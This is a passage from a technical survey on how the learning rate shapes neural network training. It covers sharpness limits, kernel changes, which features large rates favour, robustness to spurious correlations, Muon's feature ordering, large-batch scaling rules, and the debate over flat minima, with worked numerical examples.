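A better test would train one network from the same starting weights at several learning rates, using full-batch gradient descent and squared loss. Some of the rates would be too low for the sharpness to reach 2/η. All the runs would stop at the same training loss, and researchers would then measure the average k and the local elasticity ratio of He and Su at different input distances. For a small gradient step, the ratio is K(x, x′)/K(x, x), so the labels don't affect it.

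The patch argument would gain support if the ratio at a fixed distance fell as η rose, but only in the runs that reached the limit. It would fail as an explanation of stiffness if k fell enough to satisfy the limit while the ratio stayed the same or rose, or if the ratio fell just as much in runs that never reached the limit. The test would take little compute, since Kwag and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one GPU for 10,000 steps of their fully connected network.

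### Does the learning rate change the kernel itself?

The patch argument concerns how strongly gradients can add up. A rival account is that larger rates lead the network to learn different features and so change which examples move together. This could not happen in the lazy regime, where the kernel stays fixed. But *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) reports that in ordinary networks the kernel changes rapidly at first and then at a steady, slower speed. Lazy-regime theory described training poorly even at extremely low learning rates, so the kernel doesn't need a large rate to change.

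Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, tracked the kernel in standard image classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured the distance between two kernels as one minus the cosine between their matrices, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. The kernel changed a lot during roughly the first 2,000 steps, then kept changing within a narrow region. These later changes still affected test accuracy, which was generally better the later they switched to a model linear in the weights, in effect freezing the kernel. One of their runs did not show this two-phase pattern. They did not vary the learning rate.

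Jiang and colleagues did vary it, and they use a two-layer linear network to explain why larger rates aligned the kernel more closely with the training targets. Under their assumptions, the output on the training examples is c·v, where c is the size of the second layer's weights and v is a list with one number per example. The kernel is c²XᵀX + vvᵀ, where the columns of X are the inputs. At an exact fit v = y/c, so the entry for two examples is

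K(x, x′) = c² x·x′ + yy′/c²

The first term depends on how similar the inputs are, and the second on whether their targets agree. The sharpness is about c² times a constant that depends on the data, so once training reaches the 2/η limit, doubling the learning rate roughly halves c². The first term then halves and the second doubles.

For example, take two perpendicular inputs of length 1 that both have target 1. The cosine between their gradients is 1/(1 + c⁴), which rises from 0.10 to 0.31 when c² falls from 3 to 1.5. A step on one example therefore has a larger effect on the other, relative to its effect on the first. If the targets are 1 and −1, the kernel entry for the pair is negative. But if both predictions are still too close to zero, their errors also have opposite signs, so a step on one example lowers the loss on the other. The 2019 version of the stiffness paper shows this pattern.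 Unlike the patch table, this network satisfies the limit by shortening its gradients, which also makes them more aligned.

The proof shows that when the sharpness is above the limit and falling during training, c² shrinks while the length of v grows. The growth comes from a term proportional to η², which gradient flow doesn't have. The result depends on strong assumptions, including that only one eigenvalue is at the limit and that the loss is no higher after a spike than before it.

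Experiments matched this timing. In the fully connected network on CIFAR-10, the alignment score rose by 0.0048 per step during one period while sharpness fell, then fell by 0.0014 per step while sharpness rose again. Jiang and colleagues also ran the network's central flow and removed its sharpness penalty at various points. The alignment score ended up lower when the flow continued without the penalty. This is good evidence that the stability limit changes the kernel, at least with full batches and squared loss.

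One of their measurements is evidence against the patches shrinking. If patches shrank, the kernel's eigenvalues should become more even in size, because no single group would dominate. In the two-layer linear network, the relative sizes of the eigenvalues barely changed with the learning rate, but the leading eigenvectors grouped different examples together. Jastrzębski and colleagues found a more even spread at larger rates, but they measured loss gradients under SGD, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

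Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, propose a link between the kernel's evolution and smoothness. They consider patterns of change in the function. Each has a speed m, the rate at which the current kernel removes errors in that pattern, and a cost b, which is high if few weight settings allow the function to move that way. In their theory, random noise in training favours kernels with a low value of

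(σ²/2) × log det(M⁻¹ + B)

where M and B are the matrices that hold the speeds and the costs. Suppose that two patterns have speeds 10 and 1, and costs 0.1 and 1. If the fast pattern is the cheap one, the determinant is (0.1 + 0.1)(1 + 1) = 0.4. If it is the expensive one, the determinant is (0.1 + 1)(1 + 0.1) = 1.21. The noise therefore favours kernels that learn cheap patterns quickly. Zhang and colleagues argue that in ReLU networks the smooth patterns are the cheap ones, because they require less movement of the neurons' creases.

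The noise strength σ² is the learning rate times the variance of the label noise, so a larger rate should strengthen this preference. A kernel that learns smooth patterns fastest spreads each update over a wide region, so the theory suggests smoother functions whose updates reach further. The theory assumes the noise is equally strong in every direction. This is approximately true when each step uses fresh examples with very noisy labels, but not for ordinary batches from a fixed dataset.

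The kernel account therefore has stronger support than the patch argument. It fits the smoothness theorems but not the revised stiffness result. A function could still be smoother and have more local updates, but no experiment has measured both properties in the same runs.

The table lists the main measures and how they respond to a larger learning rate.

| Measure | What moves | What it reads out | Effect of a larger rate |
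|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | Weights, in the most sharply curved direction | Rise in the training loss | Lower limit (2/η with full batches) |
| Weighted total of slope changes | Input | How much the function bends | Lower ceiling in networks with one hidden layer |
| Geometric complexity | Input, near the training points | How steep the function is | Lower in experiments |
| Critical length ξ | Weights, by a step for one example | Distance at which the step stops helping others of the same class | Shorter in the 2020 version, longer in the 2019 version |
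| Local elasticity ratio | Weights, by a step for one example | Change in the prediction for another example | Not tested |
| Kernel–target alignment | Weights, by steps for all examples | Whether updates carry over between examples with the same target | Higher in experiments |

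## Which features does the learning-rate schedule select?

The kernel experiments suggest that a larger learning rate changes which features a network learns. A feature here is any property of the input that helps predict the label, such as an object's shape or the colour of its background. Most training runs lower the rate over time, so the features a network ends up with may also depend on when it trained at each rate.

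### Why training starts with a large rate

People who train image classifiers usually start with a large learning rate and cut it, often tenfold, once progress stalls. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, illustrate the benefit by training a WideResNet, a ResNet with more channels per layer, on CIFAR-10, with one run starting at 0.1 and another at 0.01. For the first 60 epochs, the run at 0.01 did better on the training images and on new ones. After the first cut, the run started at 0.1 overtook it on new images and stayed ahead. The large rate must therefore have done something useful before the cut that the accuracy did not yet show.

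The traditional explanation of learning-rate decay is that a large rate makes fast progress but keeps the weights bouncing around the minimum, and a smaller rate then lets them settle. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?*, tested this by training a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and cutting the rate at different times. The final loss and test accuracy were almost the same regardless of when they cut it. With SGD, accuracy jumped clearly after a cut and levelled off lower without one.

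Kaichao You and colleagues inferred that full-batch training of a modern network either converges or diverges, in which case lowering the learning rate would have nothing to fix. That part of their argument no longer holds, because two years later Cohen and colleagues described the edge of stability, a lasting state between the two. The measurement still suggests that the benefit of lowering the rate comes largely from what batch noise does while the rate is high.

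### Two accounts from 2019

Li and colleagues attribute the benefit to the order in which a network learns two kinds of pattern. They built a classification task, with labels +1 and −1, in which they could prove that the order matters. The linear pattern is a cloud of points that a flat boundary can divide by label. It is easy to fit, but learning it well takes many examples because the boundary has d coefficients, one per input dimension. The three-point pattern consists of three nearby directions in a row, labelled −1, +1 and −1. No flat boundary can separate the middle one from both neighbours, but a nonlinear network needs only a few examples to learn the pattern.

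If t is the position along the row and the three points are at −0.1, 0 and 0.1, two neurons are enough:

f(t) = 0.5 − ReLU(−20t − 1) − ReLU(20t − 1)

The outputs are −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, as required. The slope changes by 20 at each of the two knots, and these changes must be larger when the points are closer together. The linear pattern requires no change in slope.

In the informal version of the theorem, 20% of the examples contain only the linear pattern, 20% only the three-point pattern, and 60% both. The outcomes are:

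| Start of training | Learns first | Examples that teach the linear pattern | Examples that teach the three-point pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large rate, then a cut | Linear pattern | 80% | 20% |
| Small rate throughout | Three-point pattern | 20% | All that contain it |

Under the logistic loss, examples that a network already classifies confidently contribute almost no gradient. A network that starts at a small learning rate fits the mixed examples by their three-point pattern, so it has only 20% of the data left for learning the linear pattern. A network that starts at a large rate fits the mixed examples by their linear pattern instead, and the remaining 20% of the data is enough to learn the three-point pattern.

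The shortage is more extreme in the full theorem, where the number of examples is many times d but only about d/2 of them contain the linear pattern alone. The small-rate network has to learn d coefficients from these.

The proof relies on noise in the updates, which Li and colleagues model as random numbers added to each gradient. At a large rate, the noise keeps the network from learning the three-point pattern. They also prove that a small rate works just as well if the designer adds noise inside the network and reduces it later. In their model, the large rate matters because it makes training noisier. This fits the finding that cutting the rate did not help full-batch training.

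To test the idea on real images, researchers added a small patch that a network could memorise to CIFAR-10 images. A network that started at a small learning rate memorised the patch immediately and did worse on images without it. A network that started at a large rate did not use the patch until the rate was cut.

Kaichao You and colleagues propose that a large learning rate stops the network from memorising noisy data, and that cutting the rate then lets it learn complex patterns. They tested this on an artificial dataset with ten classes. Half of the examples contain simple patterns, with 10 variants per class, and the other half contain complex patterns, with 100 variants per class. A WideResNet learned the simple patterns quickly at a large rate, and most of the jump in accuracy after each cut came from the complex ones.

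On clean data, a small constant learning rate did about as well as a large rate that was cut during training. When 10% of the data was noise, the network trained at the small constant rate memorised more of the noise and did worse on the complex patterns.

Both groups think that a large rate delays the learning of complicated patterns until the rate is cut, but they disagree about why a small rate does harm. Li and colleagues think the network learns complicated patterns too early and so learns the simple but noisy ones poorly, while You and colleagues think it memorises noise and so learns the complicated patterns poorly. The datasets explain much of the difference. No example in the dataset that You and colleagues built contains both kinds of pattern, so the competition in Li and colleagues' theorem cannot arise. This may be why a small rate did no harm there until they added noise.

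You and colleagues also looked for the effect in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, cutting the learning rate twice. They measured how far the accuracy gained in each stage carried over to other image collections. On Caltech-256, a set of everyday objects, the second stage raised accuracy by 5.7 points, compared with 15.3 points on ImageNet, a ratio of 0.37. In the third stage the ratio was 0.33. It also fell on collections of birds and indoor scenes. On hand-drawn sketches it fell from 0.02 to −0.06, so what the network learned after the last cut slightly reduced accuracy on them. These figures are for networks whose earlier layers stayed frozen. The ratios also fell when they retrained all the layers, though the drop on birds was tiny. The results are consistent with later stages adding more specialised features, although the ratio doesn't identify those features.

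### A narrow band of useful starting rates

*Large Learning Rates Improve Generalization* (Lobacheva, Pockonechnyy and colleagues, 2023) found that the best range for a large starting rate is much narrower than people usually assume. *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues, 2024) extended this work and examined the features the networks learn.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues first had to make sure that a constant learning rate really was constant. Most modern networks normalise their signals, so doubling a layer's weights doesn't change its output. But it does halve the gradient, and a step of the same length turns the doubled weights through half the angle. The effective learning rate is therefore η divided by the squared length of the weights, and it falls as the weights grow, even when η is fixed. To prevent this, they made a ResNet-18 fully insensitive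 to the scale of its weights and kept the weights at a fixed length.

They trained this network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at a constant rate. Then they either trained it for another 200 epochs at a small rate or averaged the weights from several consecutive epochs at the original rate. The first stage fell into one of three regimes, which Kodryan and colleagues had described in 2022:

- **Convergence.** At low rates the loss falls close to zero.
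- **Chaotic equilibrium.** At middle rates the loss stops falling and fluctuates around some level above zero.
- **Divergence.** At high rates the network does no better than guessing.

Within the convergence regime, higher rates gave better accuracy, but neither averaging nor a lower rate in the second stage improved it further. Starting just above the convergence threshold, in the lower part of the chaotic regime, gave the best final accuracy, although accuracy at the end of the first stage was worse than in the convergence regime. The choice of small rate for the second stage made no difference.

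When the starting rate was higher in the chaotic regime, the advantage disappeared and the outcome depended on the second rate. Sadrtdinov and colleagues recovered most of the advantage by adding an intermediate stage at a rate inside the best band. This helps explain why gradual schedules work well in practice. They pass through the band on the way down, so the starting rate doesn't have to be exactly right.

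Longer training was not a substitute for the high rate. Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained networks at constant rates near the threshold for up to 20,000 epochs, a hundred times the usual budget. Just above the threshold, some networks converged and were about as accurate as those trained in two stages. But the time needed rose so steeply with the rate that the researchers consider the best accuracy out of reach for a constant rate.

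The experiments measured the error of networks on the straight line between two solutions to see whether the runs ended up in the same low-loss region. If two networks each misclassify 5% of images but the network with their average weights misclassifies 30%, the barrier between them is 25 points. When the starting learning rate was in the best band, solutions from different second-stage rates were close together, with almost no barrier between them. When it was higher, the solutions were further apart and there was a barrier on the training images. So in the best band, the first stage had already determined which low-loss region the network would end in.

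The results also appeared in ordinary training, with changing weight norms, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation. A standard ResNet-18 reached about 95% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the learning rate started in the best band and was cut once, matching a standard schedule. The advantage of starting in this band was smaller for a vision transformer trained with Adam and for a three-layer convolutional network. The threshold was harder to locate because data augmentation kept the network from converging fully at low learning rates.

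### Which features the best band selects

Sadrtdinov and colleagues built a dataset to measure which features a network uses. Each input has 32 numbers arranged in 16 pairs, and any single pair is enough to determine the class. They trained a small network on 512 examples, then tested it on inputs in which only one pair was informative and the other 15 lay on the boundary between the classes.

At low learning rates, accuracy was similar whichever pair was informative, and the network used none of them reliably. Near the convergence threshold, accuracy on one pair rose far above the rest. This concentration was strongest in the best band of learning rates, where accuracy after the second stage also peaked. Both declined at higher rates. Since all 16 pairs were equally useful, the network benefited from learning a few pairs well, regardless of which ones. Overall accuracy improved only slightly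 in this example.

Real images don't come with a list of features, so the researchers used spatial frequencies instead. Low frequencies carry broad patches of light and colour, and high frequencies carry fine detail. The researchers filtered each test image to keep one range of frequencies and measured how well the network classified the result.

Networks trained at low learning rates relied about equally on all frequency ranges, with slightly more weight on the overall colour and the low frequencies. At the best learning rates, accuracy on the middle frequencies was much higher than on the others, and it rose further in the second stage of training. Past studies have linked these frequencies to good generalisation in image classification. The pattern also appeared on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. It was weak in the three-layer network, and in the vision transformer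 it depended on where the low frequencies ended and the middle ones began.

A filtered image is unlike any training image, so the test measures what the network can do with a frequency range alone. The network may rely on that range differently when the whole image is present. Still, the result is in some tension with both 2019 accounts, in which a large rate favours patterns that are easy to fit. Sadrtdinov and colleagues suggest that a large rate can favour more complex features if they are more useful for the task.

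### Why large rates can favour few features

Sparsity can mean that a network uses few features of the input, as in these experiments, or that few of its neurons are active for each input. Sadrtdinov and colleagues summarise two 2023 papers on the second kind. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that when the loss hovers around a constant level under a large learning rate, training eventually reaches solutions in which few neurons fire. Ahn and colleagues found that a ReLU network needs a large rate to learn threshold neurons, which stay off until their input passes a certain level. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 0.5) outputs zero for background noise of size 0.2. One-input networks also learn functions with fewer knots at larger rates, which is another sign of the same tendency.

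A network with two weights shows how noise could favour few features. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, study networks that learn to copy their input from noisy labels. The smallest case is the earlier model f(x) = a·b·x, with weights w₁ and w₂ and noisy labels. On the curve of equally good weights, w₁w₂ = 1, the individual examples' gradients have an average squared length of

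4(w₁² + w₂²)

SGD reached the curve quickly and then moved along it to w₁ = w₂ = 1 or w₁ = w₂ = −1, where this expression is smallest. Smith and colleagues derived a penalty on batch gradients that predicts this movement.

In a diagonal linear network, the coefficient βᵢ of each feature is a product uᵢvᵢ of two weights. The smallest possible value of uᵢ² + vᵢ² for a given βᵢ is 2|βᵢ|, so if the features have similar sizes, the same penalty acts on the sum of the |βᵢ|, which tends to set many coefficients to zero. The penalty acts only while errors on individual examples remain, and a learning rate above the convergence threshold keeps those errors from vanishing. This could explain why feature sparsity peaks at such rates, though nobody appears to have tested that explanation in a deep network.

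A larger rate does not always favour fewer features, however. Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *Mind the Drift*, give an example with three features and two training points, (√2, 0, 1) and (0, √2, 1), both with target 3.1. A sparse solution uses only the third feature, with coefficient 3.1. A dense solution uses the first two, each with coefficient 2.19. For balanced weights, the two compare as follows:

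| Quantity | Sparse solution | Dense solution |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the coefficients' sizes | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues | 6.2 | 8.8 |
| Sharpness (largest eigenvalue) | 6.2 | 4.4 |

A penalty on the sum of the eigenvalues favours the sparse solution, but the stability limit on the largest eigenvalue favours the dense one. With full-batch gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.3 gives a limit of 6.7, and both solutions are stable. At 0.4 the limit falls to 5, and the sparse solution becomes unstable. Consistent with this, Sanyal and colleagues found a sparser solution at 0.3 and a denser one at 0.4.

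Sanyal and colleagues base their own explanation on the path of training. Each finite step multiplies uᵢ² − vᵢ² by 1 − z², where z is the learning rate times the gradient for that coefficient, so the difference shrinks as in the model f(x) = a·b·x. In the example, the third feature has the largest gradient. When its z has size 0.5, the other two have size about 0.35, so the difference falls by 25% for the third feature and by 12.5% for the others. The smaller the difference becomes, the larger the penalty for using that feature in the final solution. They call the accumulated effect the Gain, a quantity that Even and colleagues introduced in 2023. In this example it favours the dense solution.

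The Drift is a second effect of roughly ⅔z³ per step that depends on the sign of z. It builds up while the gradients keep the same sign, as they do early in training. In the example at a rate of 0.3, it favoured the third feature and offset much of the Gain. At the edge of stability, the gradients change sign at nearly every step, so the Drift mostly cancels while the Gain keeps growing.

Sanyal and colleagues also tested a larger problem with 768 features, only four of which mattered, and 48 noise-free examples. The learning rate was 0.35 for 500 epochs, then 0.05. Neither full-batch gradient descent nor SGD came close to the four-feature solution, and lowering the rate didn't help. Their own update rule, designed to shift the Gain towards features with small gradients, came much closer. Because the labels had no noise, the penalty on batch gradients faded as the network fitted them, which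 may be why SGD did no better than full-batch gradient descent.

### Misleading features

A classifier trained mostly on images of cows on grass and camels on sand may label a cow on a beach as a camel. The background is spuriously correlated with the label, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the learning rate affects how much a network relies on such features.

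Most of the datasets combine a true feature with an easier, misleading one. In Colored MNIST, for example, a digit's colour matches its label in 97.5% of the training images but is unrelated to the label in the test images. In most experiments, each network was trained at a constant learning rate until it classified every training image correctly. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the learning rates tested.

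| Dataset | Misleading feature | Network | Test accuracy | Share of accuracy kept after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Colour of the digit | Fully connected | 73–76% | 0.94–0.97 |
| Colored MNIST | Colour of the digit | ResNet-18 | 68–92% | 0.25–0.77 |
| Double MNIST | A second, brighter digit | ResNet-50 | 42–96% | 0.23–0.50 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | A digit paired with the photo | ResNet-18 | 26–48% | 0.31–0.74 |
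| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Type of image damage | ResNet-18 | 35–48% | 0.27–0.80 |
| CelebA (faces) | Hair colour | Swin (vision transformer) | 41–48% (worst group) | 0.34–0.61 |

The last column shows how compressible the networks are. Barsbey and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the neurons or filters and measured how much of the accuracy remained. Accuracy and compressibility generally both rose with the learning rate. The learning rate mattered most for the larger networks and hardly at all for some small ones.

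The experiments left out any rate at which training diverged or test accuracy dropped by more than 25%, so they do not show much of the decline at very high rates that Sadrtdinov and colleagues observed. Every network in the main experiments fitted its training images completely, so the results apply to the top of the convergence regime and not to the band above it.

Barsbey and colleagues explain the effect by confident mistakes. Early in training, a network learns the easy feature at any rate. It then classifies most images correctly and gets the few conflicting ones wrong. A large rate makes the weights and outputs grow quickly, so the network becomes confident in both cases. Suppose that it favours its colour-based answer by a margin of k. Under the logistic loss, an image whose colour matches its label costs log(1 + e^(−k)), and a conflicting one costs log(1 + e^k). If 2.5% of the images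 conflict, their influence grows quickly with k:

| Margin (k) | Conflicting images' share of the loss | Their share of the gradient at the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 62% | 34% |
| 5 | 95% | 79% |

At a margin of 5, a small minority of images produces most of the gradient, which pushes the network away from using colour. With a small learning rate, the margin grows more slowly, and the network can keep using colour while it memorises the exceptions.

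The evidence for this mechanism is mostly correlational. Across learning rates, test accuracy closely tracked the peak share of the loss that came from conflicting images during training. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well, reached 91.8% on Colored MNIST, against 92.2% for tuning the learning rate alone. On MNIST-CIFAR it reached 40%, against 47%, so reweighting may not fully explain the learning rate's effect. Combining a high learning rate with a penalty on large weights gave 94% on Colored MNIST, the best result in that comparison.

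This account can be reconciled with that of Li and colleagues. In both, the network starts with the easy pattern. In the 2019 theorem that pattern is always right, so the network can keep it. In Colored MNIST it is sometimes wrong, and a large rate penalises those errors heavily. The account is harder to reconcile with the claim that a large rate suppresses memorisation, since an image with a conflicting colour initially looks much like a mislabelled one. In the full-batch experiments of Kwag and colleagues, a larger rate sped up learning on mislabelled images. Learning the digit's shape lets the network predict the label of a conflicting image but not of a mislabelled one, which may be why the same penalty helps in one case and not in the other.

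A large learning rate has most of its effect early in training. Barsbey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 0.1 and cut the rate to 0.001 after different numbers of steps. Training at 0.1 for only 1,000 steps, about two epochs, gave almost all of the benefit. CIFAR-10 was not designed to contain a misleading feature, but networks trained at higher rates paid less attention to backgrounds and more to the outlines of objects. Barsbey and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary datasets contain hidden spurious correlations, and that large rates help on these datasets partly because they make networks rely less on those correlations.

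They also found that higher rates made neurons' activity sparser, as Andriushchenko and colleagues had reported. But accuracy and compressibility started to improve at rates too low to make activity sparser, so sparse activity is more likely to be a consequence of large rates than the reason they help. Neurons affected by neural shattering also fire on few points, so sparse activity is not a reliable sign of good features.

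### Do other optimisers keep the preference for simple features?

Barsbey and colleagues saw similar benefits from larger rates with Adam, with AdamW on a falling schedule, and with PSGD, an optimiser that rescales gradients by estimated curvature. There are theoretical reasons to expect something different from Muon, which replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with a matrix that has the same directions but equal strength in all of them. This discards the gradient's size, which normally indicates how important a feature is.

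Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, work out the consequences for a two-layer linear network. Each feature has a target strength λ, and θ is the strength that the network has learned so far. Up to a constant rescaling of time, the two methods follow

gradient flow: dθ/dt = θ(λ − θ)

full-batch Muon: dθ/dt = √θ × sign(λ − θ)

Under gradient flow, stronger features grow faster, so the network learns features one after another and passes through simple solutions on the way. With full-batch Muon, every feature grows at the same speed until it reaches its target, as earlier work in 2026 also found.

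Noise from small batches restores the ordering. Suppose that the gradient for a feature is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The sign of the sum is then positive only slightly more often than negative, and its average is about 0.08. If the gradient is 0.1, the average is about 0.008. So the average update is again proportional to the gradient, and the equation becomes

small-batch Muon: dθ/dt = √θ (λ − θ)

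For two features with target strengths of 10 and 1, both starting at 0.001, the times to reach half of the target are:

| Method | Strong feature (λ = 10) | Weak feature (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 0.9 | 6.9 |
| Full-batch Muon | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Small-batch Muon | 0.6 | 1.7 |

The time units differ between rows, so times can be compared only within a row. With full-batch Muon, the weak feature finishes first. With small batches, the strong feature finishes first again, though by a smaller factor than under gradient flow. The gap widens in deeper networks.

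The final solution can still differ between training methods. For a diagonal linear network that starts near zero, gradient flow minimises the sum of the |βᵢ|, but Jacobs and Burkholz prove that the small-batch version of Muon minimises the sum of |βᵢ|^(1 + 1/L), where L is the number of layers. With two layers the exponent is 1.5. If two features are identical, a coefficient of 1 on one of them then gives a sum of 1, while 0.5 on each gives 0.71, so the method spreads the weight across both. As the network gets deeper, the exponent approaches 1 and the method again favours solutions with few features. In an experiment with 20 layers and five relevant features, full-batch training fitted the data with a dense solution, while small batches or added noise recovered the sparse one.

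Jacobs and Burkholz then trained larger models with Muon and measured the effective rank of their weight matrices, roughly the number of directions a matrix uses significantly. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, smaller batches gave a lower effective rank at every learning rate tested. For the matrices that control attention, the difference across the range of batch sizes was about 42%.

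The effect was tiny in a language model with 162 million weights trained on 3.2 billion tokens. Quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by 0.6% at a fixed learning rate and by 0.3% when the learning rate rose in proportion. The larger learning rate therefore gave slightly simpler weights at the same batch size.

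## Do larger learning rates improve generalisation?

The belief that larger learning rates help on new data came partly from experiments on batch size. The noise in SGD depends on the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size, so raising the batch size at a fixed learning rate has much the same effect on the noise as lowering the learning rate.

### The large-batch gap

Large batches are attractive because many processors can share the work of each step. By 2016, practitioners had noticed that networks trained with large batches often did worse on new data. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues measured this drop in six classifiers in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). They trained each with Adam until the loss stopped improving, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. Every network fitted at least 98% of its training examples, but the large-batch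 versions did worse on new ones.

They measured sharpness as the largest rise in the training loss within a tiny box around the final weights, divided by one plus the loss and multiplied by 100. Four of the six networks gave these results:

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
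| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Keskar and colleagues concluded that noise from small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima, which generalise worse than flat ones. But the size of the rise in sharpness poorly predicts the loss of accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose 167-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, while on CIFAR-100, sharpness rose 33-fold and accuracy fell by 5.3 points, although the tasks also differ in difficulty.

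A year later, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, closed the gap step by step. These are their accuracies for a 44-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Batches of 128 | 92.8% |
| Batches of 4,096, same learning rate and epochs | 86.1% |
| Learning rate also raised by √32, about 5.7 times | 89.3% |
| Batch normalisation also computed on groups of 128 images | 90.5% |
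| Also trained for as many steps as the small-batch run | 93.1% |

The higher rate recovered about half of the lost accuracy here, and between about 16% and 60% across the six networks tested. The run in the last row took 32 times as many epochs, so it removed the accuracy loss without making training faster.

Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, did make it faster. Their rule is to multiply the learning rate by k whenever the batch size grows by a factor of k. If the gradient barely changes over k small steps, one step that is k times as long on all their examples ends up in about the same place. Early in training the gradient changes quickly, so they raised the rate gradually over the first five epochs. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs in every case:

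| Batch size | Learning rate | Error on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.05 | 23.9% |
| 256 | 0.1 | 23.6% |
| 256 | 0.2 | 23.7% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 | 41.7% |
| 8,192 | 0.57 (raised by √32) | 26.2% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (raised by 32) | 23.7% |
| 8,192 | 6.4 | 24.1% |

The square-root rule did much worse here than the proportional one because the number of steps wasn't fixed. Raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size keeps the noise of each step constant, which is enough when the number of steps is fixed, as in the last stage of Hoffer and colleagues' experiment. When the number of epochs is fixed instead, larger batches mean fewer steps, so the ratio of learning rate to batch size has to stay constant.

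The 41.7% error probably has little to do with generalisation. With batches of 8,192, 90 epochs amount to about 14,000 steps, against 450,000 with batches of 256, so at the same learning rate the large-batch run had not gone far enough. Goyal and colleagues concluded that, on ImageNet at least, large batches make optimisation harder but do not in themselves harm generalisation. Their rule failed for batches above 8,192 images, where the error started to rise. On the older AlexNet it failed at smaller batch sizes. *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017) reports that scaling past batches of about 2,000 was difficult because training diverged at the higher learning rates.

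These results are old, but the three rows at batch size 256 are still useful because they differ only in learning rate. Across a fourfold range, the error changes by only 0.3 points and is lowest at the middle rate.

### Why a flat minimum might generalise

The usual argument treats the loss on new data as a slightly displaced copy of the training loss. Suppose that the displacement is δ along a direction with curvature λ. At the training minimum, the loss on new data is then

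½λδ²

With δ = 0.1, the extra loss is 0.05 for a curvature of 10 and 1 for a curvature of 200. The argument assumes that δ is the same at both minima, which is not guaranteed.

A second argument concerns precision. At a flat minimum, rounding the weights does little harm, so a short description is enough to specify the network, and theories of learning generally predict that networks with short descriptions generalise better. A formal relative of this idea is a bound behind sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, a training method that Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021 to seek out flat regions. With high probability and under some conditions, it gives

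loss on new data ≤ highest training loss within distance ρ of the weights + h(|w|²/ρ²)

where |w| is the length of the list of weights and h is an increasing function. A minimum that tolerates a larger ρ gets a smaller second term, but so does one with smaller weights. A flat minimum far from zero may have no better a guarantee than a sharp one close to it.

### The same function at a sharp minimum

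*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) challenged the link between flat minima and good generalisation by rescaling the weights of ReLU networks. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α changes neither the function nor its error on new data. But it multiplies the second derivatives of the loss by 1/α² for the first layer's weights and by α² for the next layer's.

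The two-weight model f(x) = a·b·x shows the effect. With (1, 1) as the only training point, the loss is ½(ab − 1)², and the sharpness at an exact fit is a² + b², as before. The third and fourth columns of this table give the highest loss within a distance of 0.1 of the weights, first for ordinary distance and then with each weight's move divided by the weight's own size:

| Weights (a, b) | Sharpness | Highest loss, ordinary distance | Highest loss, relative distance |
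|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| (3, 1/3) | 9.1 | 0.046 | 0.011 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100 | 0.50 | 0.011 |

All three rows compute the same function. Dinh and colleagues proved that for any minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with a non-zero Hessian, there are minima that compute the same function and are as sharp as we like. They also considered defining flatness as the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays low. In the example, this region is the strip around the curve ab = 1. The strip narrows as a grows, but so slowly that its area is infinite, so every minimum on the curve would be infinitely flat under this definition.

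Rescaling can move a good function to a sharp minimum, but it can't always move a bad function to a flat one, because it can lower the sharpness only so far. In the example, the sharpness is never below 2. Training at a fixed learning rate also avoids the extreme rows. At η = 0.3 the limit on sharpness is 6.7, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (3, 1/3). *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) similarly finds that, after rescaling, the gradients can become so large that SGD jumps to a different function. The rescaling objection is therefore a bigger problem for correlations between sharpness and accuracy than for the stability theorems, which count a function as reachable if any one of its weight settings is flat enough.

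### Correcting for scale

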